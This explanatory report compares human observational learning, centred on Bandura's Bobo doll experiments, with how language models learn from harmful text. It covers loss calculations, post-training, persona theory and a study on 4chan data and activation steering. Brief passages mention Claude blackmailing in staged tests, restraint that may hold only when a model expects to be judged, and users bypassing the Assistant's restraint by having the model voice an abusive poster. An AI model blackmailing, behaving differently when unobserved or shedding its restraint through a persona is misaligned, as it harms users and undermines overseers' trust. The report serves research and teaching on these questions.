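# How Learning from Harmful Text Differs Between People and Language Models

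## Observational learning and next-token prediction

Observational learning is learning a behaviour by watching, or reading about, someone else doing it. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, many of them about what children and adults learn from a violent adult, film or story. Next-token prediction is a way of training a computer program on text. Given the beginning of a passage, the program assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training adjusts the program to raise the probability of the token that did. Large language models, the programs behind chat products such as Claude and ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge of language and the world this way, from text that contains a good deal of cruelty.

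People and language models both learn from other people's examples, often when nobody meant to teach them. Research on media effects (how films, television, games and books influence their audiences) has produced fairly detailed findings about when people do and don't copy the violence they see. Whether those findings apply to language models depends on how similar the two kinds of learning are.

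In psychology, a "model" is the person a learner watches, whereas a language model is itself the learner. From here on, this report therefore uses "demonstrator" for the person or character whose behaviour someone observes, even when describing studies that use the term "model".

### The Bobo doll experiment

The best-known demonstration of observational learning took place at Stanford University's nursery school. Earlier work had shown that young children imitate an adult who is in the room with them. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested whether children would still imitate the adult in a different place, after the adult had gone. They recruited 36 boys and 36 girls, aged three to five. Twenty-four children watched an aggressive adult, 24 watched a quiet one and 24 watched nobody. Because children who were already aggressive might copy aggression more readily, the researchers collected ratings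 of every child's aggressiveness beforehand, grouped the children into threes with similar scores, and randomly assigned one child from each group to each condition.

Each child sat at a small table making pictures with stickers and potato prints. In the opposite corner was an adult, a man for half the children and a woman for the rest, with a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflated doll called Bobo. Nobody asked the child to watch. Some children saw a quiet adult, who built with the construction set and ignored the doll. Others saw an aggressive adult, who began the same way but after about a minute started attacking the doll and continued for the rest of the ten minutes. This adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit its head with the mallet, tossed it in the air and kicked it around the room, while saying things like "Pow" and "Kick him". The acts were deliberately unusual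 so that imitation would be easy to recognize. Any child might punch an inflatable doll unprompted, but a child who sat on it, punched its nose and then reached for the mallet was almost certainly copying the adult.

The test took place in a different room. On the way there, the experimenter let the child play with some attractive toys for about two minutes, then said they were for other children, so that every child arrived somewhat annoyed. The child then spent twenty minutes with a mixed collection of toys, including a smaller Bobo doll and a mallet, while observers behind a one-way mirror recorded the child's behavior in five-second intervals.

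Twenty-two of the 24 children who had watched the aggressive adult performed that adult's peculiar acts. Such acts were rare among the other children, about 70 per cent of whom performed none. About a third of the children who had seen the aggression also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", and none of the other children did.

The effect was fairly specific. The groups did not differ in plain punching of the doll or play with toy guns. Children who had seen the aggression hit other objects with the mallet more than children who had seen no adult, with a mean score of 20.0 against 13.3, but the difference could be due to chance. They did show more aggression of other kinds than the children who had watched the quiet adult. The man who served as a demonstrator also scored the sessions. He was not told the group of any child he had not performed for, but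 many of these children revealed it by copying what they had seen. A second observer, who scored half the sessions independently, agreed with him closely. Kicking an inflated doll is also very different from hurting someone. Still, 22 out of 24 is strong evidence that children can learn a new pattern of behaviour just by watching.

The result mattered to psychologists because nobody had rewarded either the adult or the child. In an influential 1941 account, Neal Miller and John Dollard had argued that imitation needs reward. In their experiments, a leader went to one of two boxes, and observers who chose the same box got a prize. Bandura objected that a light over the correct box would have worked just as well, so the observers had learned where to go but nothing new about how to act. The Stanford children had no chance to practise on the doll while they watched, and no one rewarded them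 for copying the adult later.

Boys copied more of the physical aggression than girls did. Some of the children also judged what they saw. One said of the male demonstrator, "I want to sock like Al", while another complained that the woman's behaviour was no way for a lady to act.

### Bandura's four processes

The 1961 paper concluded that observing aggression is enough to produce imitation in children, whatever their relationship with the adult. Bandura (1971) qualified this conclusion in *Social Learning Theory*, arguing that even a prominent example does not automatically lead people to copy it. He divided observational learning into four processes, and a failure in any of them can prevent imitation.

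Observational learning starts with attention. People notice only some of what is in front of them, and to some extent they choose whom to watch. They seek out demonstrators who are appealing or whose behaviour looks useful, and ignore others who may be more skilled. Their social group also affects whom they get to watch. In Bandura's example, a member of a delinquent gang and a member of a Quaker group have very different opportunities to learn aggression. Television holds attention so well that viewers learn what they see there with or without an extra incentive.

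The observer must then store what they noticed in a form they can use once the demonstrator has gone. Bandura called this retention, and he distinguished mental images from verbal codes. Someone who watches another person walk a complicated route and remembers it as a series of right and left turns (RLRRL) will reproduce it more accurately than someone who relies on a mental picture of the journey. Rehearsal also helps, even when it is only mental. A later restatement, *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (Bandura, 2001), describes retention as an active process in which people turn what they saw into rules and general ideas, and their preconceptions and moods bias the result.

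Reproduction is the step from memory to action. A small child may have learned how to drive a car by watching, and may even be able to make each movement separately, but still be too short to operate the controls. More often, people produce a rough version first and improve it by comparing what they did with what they remember.

Motivation determines whether people act on what they have learned by watching. A person can notice an act, remember it and be able to do it, yet never do it because others would disapprove. With enough incentive, the same person will promptly do it, as children did in Bandura's 1965 experiment after watching a filmed aggressor. Psychologists therefore separate acquisition, which is learning how to do something, from performance, which is doing it. They can often measure acquisition on its own, for example by asking someone who has watched another person go through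 a maze to list the turns.

Bandura traced the incentives to three sources. People respond to the consequences of their own actions. They also respond to seeing others rewarded or punished, which is called vicarious reinforcement. Finally, they respond to their own approval or reproach, which depends on their personal standards of conduct. Someone who has learned an act from a film, and has seen it succeed, may still reject it because it violates those standards.

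Bandura held that people learn from examples described in words by the same basic process as from examples they see, though words often carry less information than pictures or a live performance. The comparison between human observers and a system that learns mainly from text depends on this claim.

### How next-token prediction works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on the subject, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. At that point the model's output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. Training then needs a measure of how badly the model did, and this measure is the loss. For a single position in a text it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

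loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and as the probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit. Suppose, to keep the example small, that the vocabulary has only four tokens. Using Jurafsky and Martin's probabilities and natural logarithms, the possible losses are these:

| Candidate token | Probability | Loss if it is the actual next token |
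|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 |

If the text continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) would affect the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the model gave "that" a probability of 0.20 the next time, the loss would be 1.61. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so the total probability of the other tokens would fall by 0.12. In practice, the procedure averages the loss over many positions before each adjustment. At every position, the model's input is the real text so far, regardless of what the model predicted earlier.

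The formula for next-token prediction loss has no term for who is speaking in the text, what happens to the speaker, or whether anyone should imitate him. If the passage is a threat in a crime novel, for example, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the next word of the threat.

To predict the next token well, a model must learn much more than grammar. It needs some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", and it needs to have stored the name Virginia Woolf to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It also learns patterns that nobody intended to teach. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences beginning "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men.

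### Base models, post-training and personas

This is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Most of the text comes from the web. One collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains 156 billion tokens of English, and a larger one called Dolma contains three trillion. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to be an assistant. To generate a passage, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The continuation tends to resemble the opening, so the start of a rant tends to produce more ranting.

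Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with preferred behaviour. In Jurafsky and Martin's outline, developers first train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, using the same loss as before. They then take pairs of candidate replies in which one has been judged better, usually by a person, and train the model to produce replies like that one. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred reply declines and mentions that embezzlement is a felony, while the other starts explaining how to create fake expense reports. This stage therefore adds a preference for one kind of conduct over another to the training signal, after the model has already learned to continue both.

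*The persona selection model*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposes a theory of what post-training does to a base model. It starts from the observation that a good predictor of text must be able to produce the characters who appear in it, whether real people, fictional villains or robots. Such a character, with its traits and way of speaking, is called a persona. A persona is distinct from the computer system that produces it, and one can discuss its psychology as one discusses Hamlet's. The Assistant is the persona that answers users in a chat product. Even a base model can produce a rough version of it if the input text is laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. According to the theory, post-training refines this character without fundamentally changing its nature. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants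 behave, but is less sure that it is complete or that it will hold as post-training gets longer and more intensive.

### Delete, keep or rewrite

Comparing language models with people is partly of practical interest, because anyone who assembles a pretraining dataset has to decide what to do with harmful text, meaning text that is abusive, depicts or praises wrongdoing, or shows an agent behaving badly.

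One option is to delete harmful text from the training data. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts web pages under five categories of harm, and within each category labels a page as safe, toxic or "topical", which falls between the other two. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged were reporting on harm. There are also reasons to keep at least some of the material. According to Jurafsky and Martin, models trained on text without the toxic parts are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity, and existing filters mistakenly remove harmless writing in African American English.

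Rewriting harmful text is a compromise between removing it and leaving it unchanged. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers used a small language model to rephrase unsafe web pages so that they explained the risks and kept the useful facts, which helped build a collection of more than 100 billion tokens. Researchers who do this hope that a learner will take a different lesson from the same subject matter when the surrounding text makes clear that something is dangerous or wrong. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) calls this a natural assumption and notes that both safety training and teaching materials in general rely on it.

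Deleting harmful text makes most sense if learning depends mainly on exposure, and rewriting it makes most sense if the framing matters. Parents and broadcasters have faced a similar choice over violent programmes, and psychologists have tested some of the answers on viewers. Their results might seem to apply to language models as well.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) likened the company's remedy to the way people have always taught values to their children, and IFLScience also presented the blackmail as a chatbot learning from fiction how to act. Anthropic's researchers had been more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model had "most likely" got its expectations of AI systems from science fiction, and they attributed the blackmail, which happened in staged tests, largely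 to gaps in safety training. But Anthropic also uses a comparison with childhood to explain why the same bad behaviour can teach different things, contrasting a child who learns to bully with a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

### Motives, identification and a stable self

In Bandura's account, whether people perform an act they have learned depends on their motives. They may not use it until they expect to gain something from it, and seeing a demonstrator punished can be enough to hold them back. Pretraining lowers a language model's loss on all of the text, including the lines of a character who is later punished. Experiments are needed to test whether a story's ending changes what the model does after training, and whether anything in the model corresponds to the difference between learning an act and performing it.

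Identification means feeling similar to a character or wishing to be like one. The child who wanted to sock like Al was identifying with him, and Bandura observed that the successes of people similar to ourselves especially motivate us. In pretraining, a language model practises predicting the words of every character in a story. If some characters still shape its later behaviour more than others, perhaps because they are AI systems like the Assistant, the model would be doing something at least comparable to identification.

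People and language models also differ in the self that does the learning. Bandura wrote that people do not revise their idea of right and wrong from week to week, and that their approval or disapproval of themselves helps determine which of the things they have learned they actually do. He made an exception for people with little commitment to any standard, who fit their behaviour to the situation. A base model can produce many personas, and post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the one it usually produces. Researchers can measure how stable that persona remains when further training includes harmful text.

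## Children who saw an aggressor punished, and a learner that must predict every voice

Television villains in the 1960s often profited from their crimes for most of an episode and were punished only at the end, on the assumption that the ending would erase what viewers had learned from the crimes. In an experiment published in 1965, Bandura tested that assumption by showing children the same attack on a Bobo doll with different endings. Children who saw the attacker punished copied him less, but they had learned his behaviour as well as the others had. A language model in pretraining also learns an aggressor's lines regardless of what happens to him later. It differs from the children in what determines whether it acts on what it has learned.

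### One film with three endings

Bandura studied 66 nursery-school children, half of them girls. Each watched a five-minute film in which an adult hit a Bobo doll in unusual ways and shouted phrases such as "Pow! Right in the nose". His group had already found that children copied a filmed adult about as readily as a live one, so a film was a fair test of what television might teach.

The three versions of the film differed only after the attack. In one, a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion" and gave him sweets and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called him a big bully, told him to quit picking on the clown and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine, according to the script quoted in Psychology of Learning's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*. The third showed no consequence.

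Each child then spent ten minutes in a playroom similar to the one in the film, while observers recorded which of the attacker's acts the child reproduced. Nobody asked the children to copy anything. Those who had seen the attacker punished reproduced significantly fewer acts than the other two groups, and the difference was especially large among girls. Children who had seen the attacker receive praise and sweets reproduced about as many acts as those who had seen no consequence. Perhaps children who see an adult hit a doll without anyone objecting already assume that hitting it is allowed, though the experiment did not test this.

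In the second test, the experimenter offered every child fruit juice and stickers for showing what the man in the film had done. The differences between the groups disappeared, and children who had seen the attacker spanked could reproduce as many of his acts as children who had seen him praised. UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas at El Paso, points out that this less famous half of the study separates Bandura's theory from its predecessors. The gap between the sexes also nearly closed. In a paper excerpted in The Harvard Crimson as *Breeding Violence on Television* (1968), Bandura reported that the girls had learned about as much of the aggression as the boys.

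### What the children had learned

Bandura concluded that the children learned the behavior just by watching the film, and that the consequences they expected determined whether they performed it. Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others*, from a psychology textbook, compares his explanation with Edward Tolman's account of latent learning. Tolman's rats explored a maze without being fed and seemed to have learned little, but they ran it almost without error once there was food at the end. In both cases, a reward revealed learning that had already happened.

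The second test is good evidence about memory but weaker evidence about aggression. A child who performs the attacker's blows for an adult holding stickers is showing what he remembers, as he might by reciting a rhyme. The offer also paid the children and showed them that an adult approved, and either could have removed the inhibition. "Equally well" means that Bandura found no difference in learning, but with only about 22 children to a group, he could have missed a modest one.

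Simply Psychology's *Bandura’s Bobo Doll Experiment on Social Learning* lists further objections to the Bobo doll studies as a group. The studies measured behaviour only minutes after the children had watched the attack. Cumberbatch found in 1990 that children who had never played with a Bobo doll were five times as likely to copy the attack as children who had, so some of the imitation may have come from curiosity about a new toy. These are serious problems for predicting playground fights from the results, but they weaken the distinction between acquisition and performance less, because all three groups were tested with the same doll.

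The finding that consequences do not affect acquisition has another limit. The children saw the whole attack before they saw its consequences, so the consequences could not have affected how closely they watched it. Bandura later wrote that expected rewards can affect learning itself, by changing what people attend to and how much they rehearse it afterwards. He thought this would matter most when people choose whom to watch. A promised reward made no difference when a television screen in a darkened room left children little choice. The 1965 result therefore applies best to people who have little choice about what they watch. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike a violent programme can look away or change the channel, and so never learn what it would have taught them.

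The children also learned the acts much better than the words, whereas a language model has only words to learn from. Murphy, in *Bandura's Bobo Doll Studies*, suggests that weak verbal skills may partly explain why the children learned the words less well, and quotes Bandura's remark that people with a narrow repertoire of behaviour tend to imitate only in fragments.

In a related experiment, disapproving of an aggressor did less to stop children from copying him than seeing him punished. Nursery-school children watched a film in which a man called Rocky bullied another, Johnny, out of his toys and food. Children who saw Johnny fight back and severely punish Rocky imitated Rocky no more than children who had seen no film. Those who saw Rocky get away with it copied him readily, and most chose him as the person they would rather be like. Yet all of them criticised him, with words such as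 "mean" and "wicked". They dealt with the conflict by finding fault with Johnny, saying he was a cry baby or should have shared in the first place. Bandura concluded that seeing someone succeed can outweigh an observer's values.

### The cost of refusing to predict an insult

During pretraining, a language model has even less control over what it is exposed to than Bandura's children had. It cannot skip a passage, and the training procedure scores its prediction at every position. A worked example shows how this scoring affects a predictor that assigns low probability to rude words.

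Suppose that at a certain kind of position in hostile discussion threads, the next word is an insult 60 per cent of the time. To keep the sums short, count all insults as one outcome and all other words as the other. If a predictor gives the insult a probability of q, its average loss at these positions is

average loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The first term covers the occasions when an insult comes and the second covers the rest. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A predictor that says 0.01 has an average loss of 2.77 nats. One that says 0.6, the true frequency, has an average loss of 0.67 nats, and no predictor with the same information can do better, because the thread really is that unpredictable. The difference between the two is the price of the wrong probability. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the prediction q from the true frequency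 p:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

= 0.6 ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.99)

= 2.46 − 0.36 ≈ 2.09 nats

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a predictor that systematically underpredicts insults has a higher expected loss than an accurate one. The gap here is 2.09 nats, which means the underpredicting one typically gives what the posters wrote about an eighth of the probability that the accurate one does. Over ten such positions, the ratio grows to about a billion to one.

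Training could reduce this loss by making the model ruder everywhere, but that would increase the loss in other threads. Suppose hostile threads supply a tenth of these positions, and in all other threads an insult comes next only 1 per cent of the time. The table gives the extra loss for four ways of predicting, averaged over all threads.

| Way of predicting | Probability of an insult in hostile threads | Probability of an insult in other threads | Extra loss per position (nats) |
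|---|---|---|---|
| Polite everywhere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Hostile everywhere | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| The same average everywhere | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted to the thread | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A model that cannot tell the threads apart does best with the average, 0.069, which is too low for hostile threads and too high for polite ones. To do better, it has to infer the kind of thread from the earlier text. Previous insults are a strong clue, and the name of the forum or a run of capital letters may be too. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a model for learning both the hostile voice and when to expect it.

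If the thread ends with a moderator banning the most abusive poster, and everyone agrees that he deserved it, the loss on his insults doesn't change. The ban is just more text to predict. From many such threads, a model could learn that people who post insults tend to get banned and then stop posting. But nothing in the loss formula trains the model to withhold an insult on that basis when the context calls for one.

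This largely matches the 1965 experiment, in which the children also acquired the aggressor's behaviour regardless of how the film ended. But a child can expect and remember a punch without throwing one. A base model has no such separation between prediction and behaviour, because the program that generates text draws words from the same probabilities that the loss function scored. If the model has learned to give an insult a probability of 0.6 after a certain opening, it will produce an insult about 60 per cent of the time after that opening. The context determines which voice the model produces, and what happened to earlier speakers affects the output only as part of that context.

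The calculation describes what training rewards, but a particular model may learn less than that. If hostile threads supplied only one position in ten thousand, predicting them perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.0002 nats per position, and a small model might lower its loss more by improving its grammar. A model may therefore learn a rare voice only roughly, because learning very common voices well reduces its loss more.

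### Predictors, imitators and simulators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, has argued that it is a mistake to think of a base model as an imitator, like the child with the mallet, because predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. He was mainly arguing against the idea that a system trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it.

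His clearest example is a list on a web page in which each line gives a large number and then the two primes that multiply to make it. Writing the list is easy, since the author picks the primes first and multiplies them. A predictor sees the product first and has to find its factors, which for large enough numbers is beyond any known practical method on an ordinary computer. Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and predicting it would require knowing something about the part of nature being studied. Authors may also spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

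Yudkowsky also argued that predicting a person's error is harder than making it, because the predictor has to model the person well enough to anticipate the error. He compared the predictor to an actress who reproduces her character's errors without being equally prone to them. He concluded that the task given to GPT models, OpenAI's family of language models, is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if systems trained on such a different task ended up thinking as humans do.

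The actress is a useful comparison for how a model might predict a hostile voice. An abusive poster writes because he is angry, and he doesn't need to understand abusive posters to do it. To predict him, a model has to infer from a few lines who is writing and what sets him off. It could in principle do that the way a novelist does, by understanding anger in detail without being angry itself.

Critics agreed that predicting internet text can require more than human ability, but they rejected the way Yudkowsky reached his conclusion. Brains also predict their sensory input, and with unlimited resources that problem would be as hard as predicting the internet. The critics thought it mattered more how a system with limited resources approaches the problem. A training objective can reward a feat that the system never achieves, just as many people would love to predict lottery numbers but can't.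 They added that the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to run a copy of the process that produces them. Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the task, not comparing it with everything a human brain could be said to be attempting.

A model may predict angry people most efficiently by running something that works like anger. If so, its hostile voice is more than a detached description, and the comparison with an actress is weaker. The loss function doesn't determine whether this happens, because it scores only the model's probabilities, and a model could produce the same probabilities by understanding anger as a novelist does or by running a working copy of it.

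The writer known as janus had proposed a different description, in which a model trained to predict is a simulator. In this view, generating text from the model is like running a physical simulation forward from a starting state. The laws of physics apply equally to a saint, a murderer and a rock, and have the character of none of them. Similarly, the trained model determines how the text unfolds, and the characters in the text, which janus called simulacra, can have different aims. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the character a base model is currently producing is hostile, and how likely a given opening is to produce such a character, than to ask whether the model itself is hostile.

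Yudkowsky rejected both this label and the other, and insisted that GPTs are predictors. Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for two things. Given some text, the trained network returns a list of probabilities, so "predictor" describes it well. Repeatedly sampling from those probabilities is a process that unfolds over time and can contain a character who argues, plans or loses his temper. "Simulator" is a reasonable name for a network used in that way.

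Applied to harmful text, janus's account usefully explains how one set of weights can produce both a vicious poster and a patient teacher. Its weakness is the analogy with physics, which makes the rule and the characters look more separate than we have reason to assume. Training on a murderer's lines changes the same weights that produce every other character, whereas physical laws do not change when a murderer appears in the universe.

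### Brains are trained by prediction too

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, objects to treating prediction as a description of what a language model is. He compares models with people at several levels of explanation. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and it gave them brains that learn from experience. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains do this largely by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting their connections when they get it wrong. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to sensory prediction, and he calls the second pair a close but inexact analogue.

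The process that shapes a mind can select for something the mind doesn't think about. A person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can vow celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for having children. A child may learn to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still ends up knowing how to add. Alexander expects the same of language models. As evidence, he cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line along curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates those curves to make comparisons. Even though the task was to predict a token, training had produced a mechanism for counting and comparing rather than a table of which words tend to follow which.

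This is a good answer to the claim that a language model cannot understand anything because it merely predicts. It also counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that a different task will produce an alien way of thinking, since the two kinds of training have more in common than he allowed. But it rests on a theory of the brain that neuroscientists have not settled, and a single study of line breaks is weak evidence of how a model represents cruelty. The argument also doesn't show that models and people turn out alike. Alexander accepts that they will differ, perhaps in some important ways, and attributes the differences to what each had to predict.

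Those differences are considerable when the examples are harmful. A child who hits another child hears the shout, feels the slap in return and sees the look on his mother's face, and he can learn to expect them before he raises his hand the next time. When he sees someone else spanked, he can work out that the same thing might happen to him. In pretraining, a model's predictions have no effect on what comes next in the text, and nothing in the text happens to the model. It can learn a great deal about punishment, but only as something that happens to others. Brains may well learn by prediction, then, and still acquire from it the kind of restraint that Bandura observed, because they also predict the results of their own behaviour.

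### What post-training restores

Unlike pretraining, post-training attaches consequences to the model's own output. It treats an insult as a bad reply to a user, even if the same insult would have been a good prediction of what a forum poster wrote. The Assistant then stays civil in conversations where many people in the pretraining data would not have.

An assistant that never insults its users can usually still recognise an insult, explain why it hurts, and write a convincing one for the villain of a novel. In that respect it resembles the children in Bandura's experiment who saw the attacker spanked. Both have an ability that they don't ordinarily show but will use when circumstances change. A request for the villain's lines makes the behaviour welcome, roughly as Bandura's offer of juice and stickers did.

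However, the restraint has a different origin. Bandura's children held back because they saw someone else punished, not because they had been punished themselves. Post-training works on replies that the model itself might give, which is closer to what Bandura called learning by direct experience. The counterpart of his film would be a story in the training data in which an abusive character is punished. The success of post-training is not evidence that such a story would restrain the Assistant.

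It is also unclear whether the Assistant holds back for a reason like the children's. They presumably expected a scolding, and copied the attack freely once an adult made it clear they wouldn't get one. Post-training might produce similar restraint, which depends on signs that someone will judge the reply. It might instead produce something closer to Bandura's third source of motivation, personal standards that apply whether or not anyone is watching. The two would look the same in any test that the model could recognise as a test. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the expected consequences while keeping the opportunity the same, as Bandura did.

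Finally, the same child refrained in the first test and performed in the second, and remembered the spanking both times. If the persona selection model is right that post-training mainly refines one character, the restraint belongs to the Assistant and need not extend to the other characters the same weights can produce. A poster in an abusive thread never had the Assistant's reluctance, so a user who gets the model to continue the thread as that poster may not have to overcome it.

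## Models trained on increasing amounts of 4chan text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added increasing amounts of abusive 4chan text to the training data of language models instead of filtering it out. They expected this to make the base model more abusive, since next-token prediction rewards a model for learning to imitate such text. They also expected it to give the model a clearer concept of abuse, which would make the abuse easier to remove afterwards.

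Earlier findings led to this idea. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data makes a model worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. Other researchers had found that post-training bypasses the part of a network that produces toxic text without erasing it, and that further training on harmless material can bring the toxic output back. Li and colleagues reasoned that if the knowledge survives anyway, developers might do better to strengthen it. They added that toxic remarks often come from speakers who don't know how many ways there are to be offensive.

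### Six mixtures of clean and toxic text

The experiment used Olmo-1B, an openly published language model with about a billion weights. The clean text came from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a filtered collection of web pages. The toxic text came from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion.

Li and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of clean text but varied the amount of 4chan text from none to 25 per cent, in steps of 5 per cent. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. The training sets ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

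The amount of clean text stayed constant, so a loss of clean text could not explain any harm from the 4chan text. But models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, so Li and colleagues compared models at the same number of training tokens on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models scored 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text, 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent 4chan text and 31.4 per cent with 25 per cent. The 4chan text did no visible harm to general knowledge, but these models had little to begin with, since guessing alone would score 25 per cent.

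### Entangled features

Li and colleagues based their prediction on a theory of how networks store concepts. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many features of a text, such as being in French or being insulting, seem to correspond to directions in this space. The further the point lies in a feature's direction, the more strongly the network represents that feature. A network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

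The entanglement of a feature is its overlap with whichever other feature it overlaps most. If v_i is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of feature i, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| among all other features j

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If three features on a plane are spread as evenly as possible, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, counting opposite directions as the same line, the two close features each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has only 0.17.

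This matters to anyone who wants to edit the network, because a push along one direction also moves the point along every direction that overlaps with it. At an entanglement of 0.94, suppressing one feature suppresses its neighbour almost as much. Some overlap is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the most entangled feature must score at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

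Li and colleagues trained a toy network with four dimensions to test whether rare features become more entangled. Its data came from three random processes, each cycling through the same four symbols by its own rules. This gave twelve features, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. The researchers varied how much data one process supplied and trained the network ten times on each dataset. When that process supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

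By analogy, filtered web text contains little abuse, so a model trained on it may have a direction for toxicity that overlaps heavily with more common, unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too. The toy experiment is only suggestive, because its features were patterns of meaningless symbols and toxicity is a much vaguer category. Li and colleagues' evidence about the Olmo models is also indirect, because they did not calculate entanglement in those models, and nobody knows how many features the models have.

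### Recognising abuse

In one test, the researchers showed each model four worked examples and then asked it whether a new statement was toxic. The statements came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hostile and harmless remarks about 13 demographic groups, and people had rated these statements for toxicity. The models' accuracy improved consistently as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose.

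A second test used linear probes to look for the concept of toxicity inside the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation from one part of the network by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and labels the text toxic if the total is high enough. Because a probe can compute little itself, an accurate one suggests that the network already represents toxicity as a direction in its activations.

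Olmo-1B has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 384 heads using 8,960 ToxiGen texts, holding back a fifth to measure accuracy. They compared a model trained only on clean text with one trained on the 25 per cent mixture. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on the mixture (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). But that model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and those are the heads that matter for the remedy Li and colleagues had in mind.

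### Producing abuse, and steering away from it

The remedy is activation steering, which Li and colleagues also call inference-time intervention. They selected 30 heads and shifted their activations towards the non-toxic side of the toxicity direction, at one of three strengths, while the model generated text. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it has to continue throughout generation.

Li and colleagues gave each model 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished passages that tend to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2, an older model. Perspective API, an automatic rating service, scored the continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. The researchers also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much the treatment damaged its general ability to predict words. The table compares the clean model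 with the one trained on the 10 per cent mixture.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
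| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it, and toxicity kept rising with the share of 4chan text up to 20 per cent. With steering, the 4chan-trained model was the less toxic of the two. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score to 16.3 and raised its loss by only 0.03 nats, while strong steering of the other model left its score at 19.8 and raised its loss by 0.28 nats.

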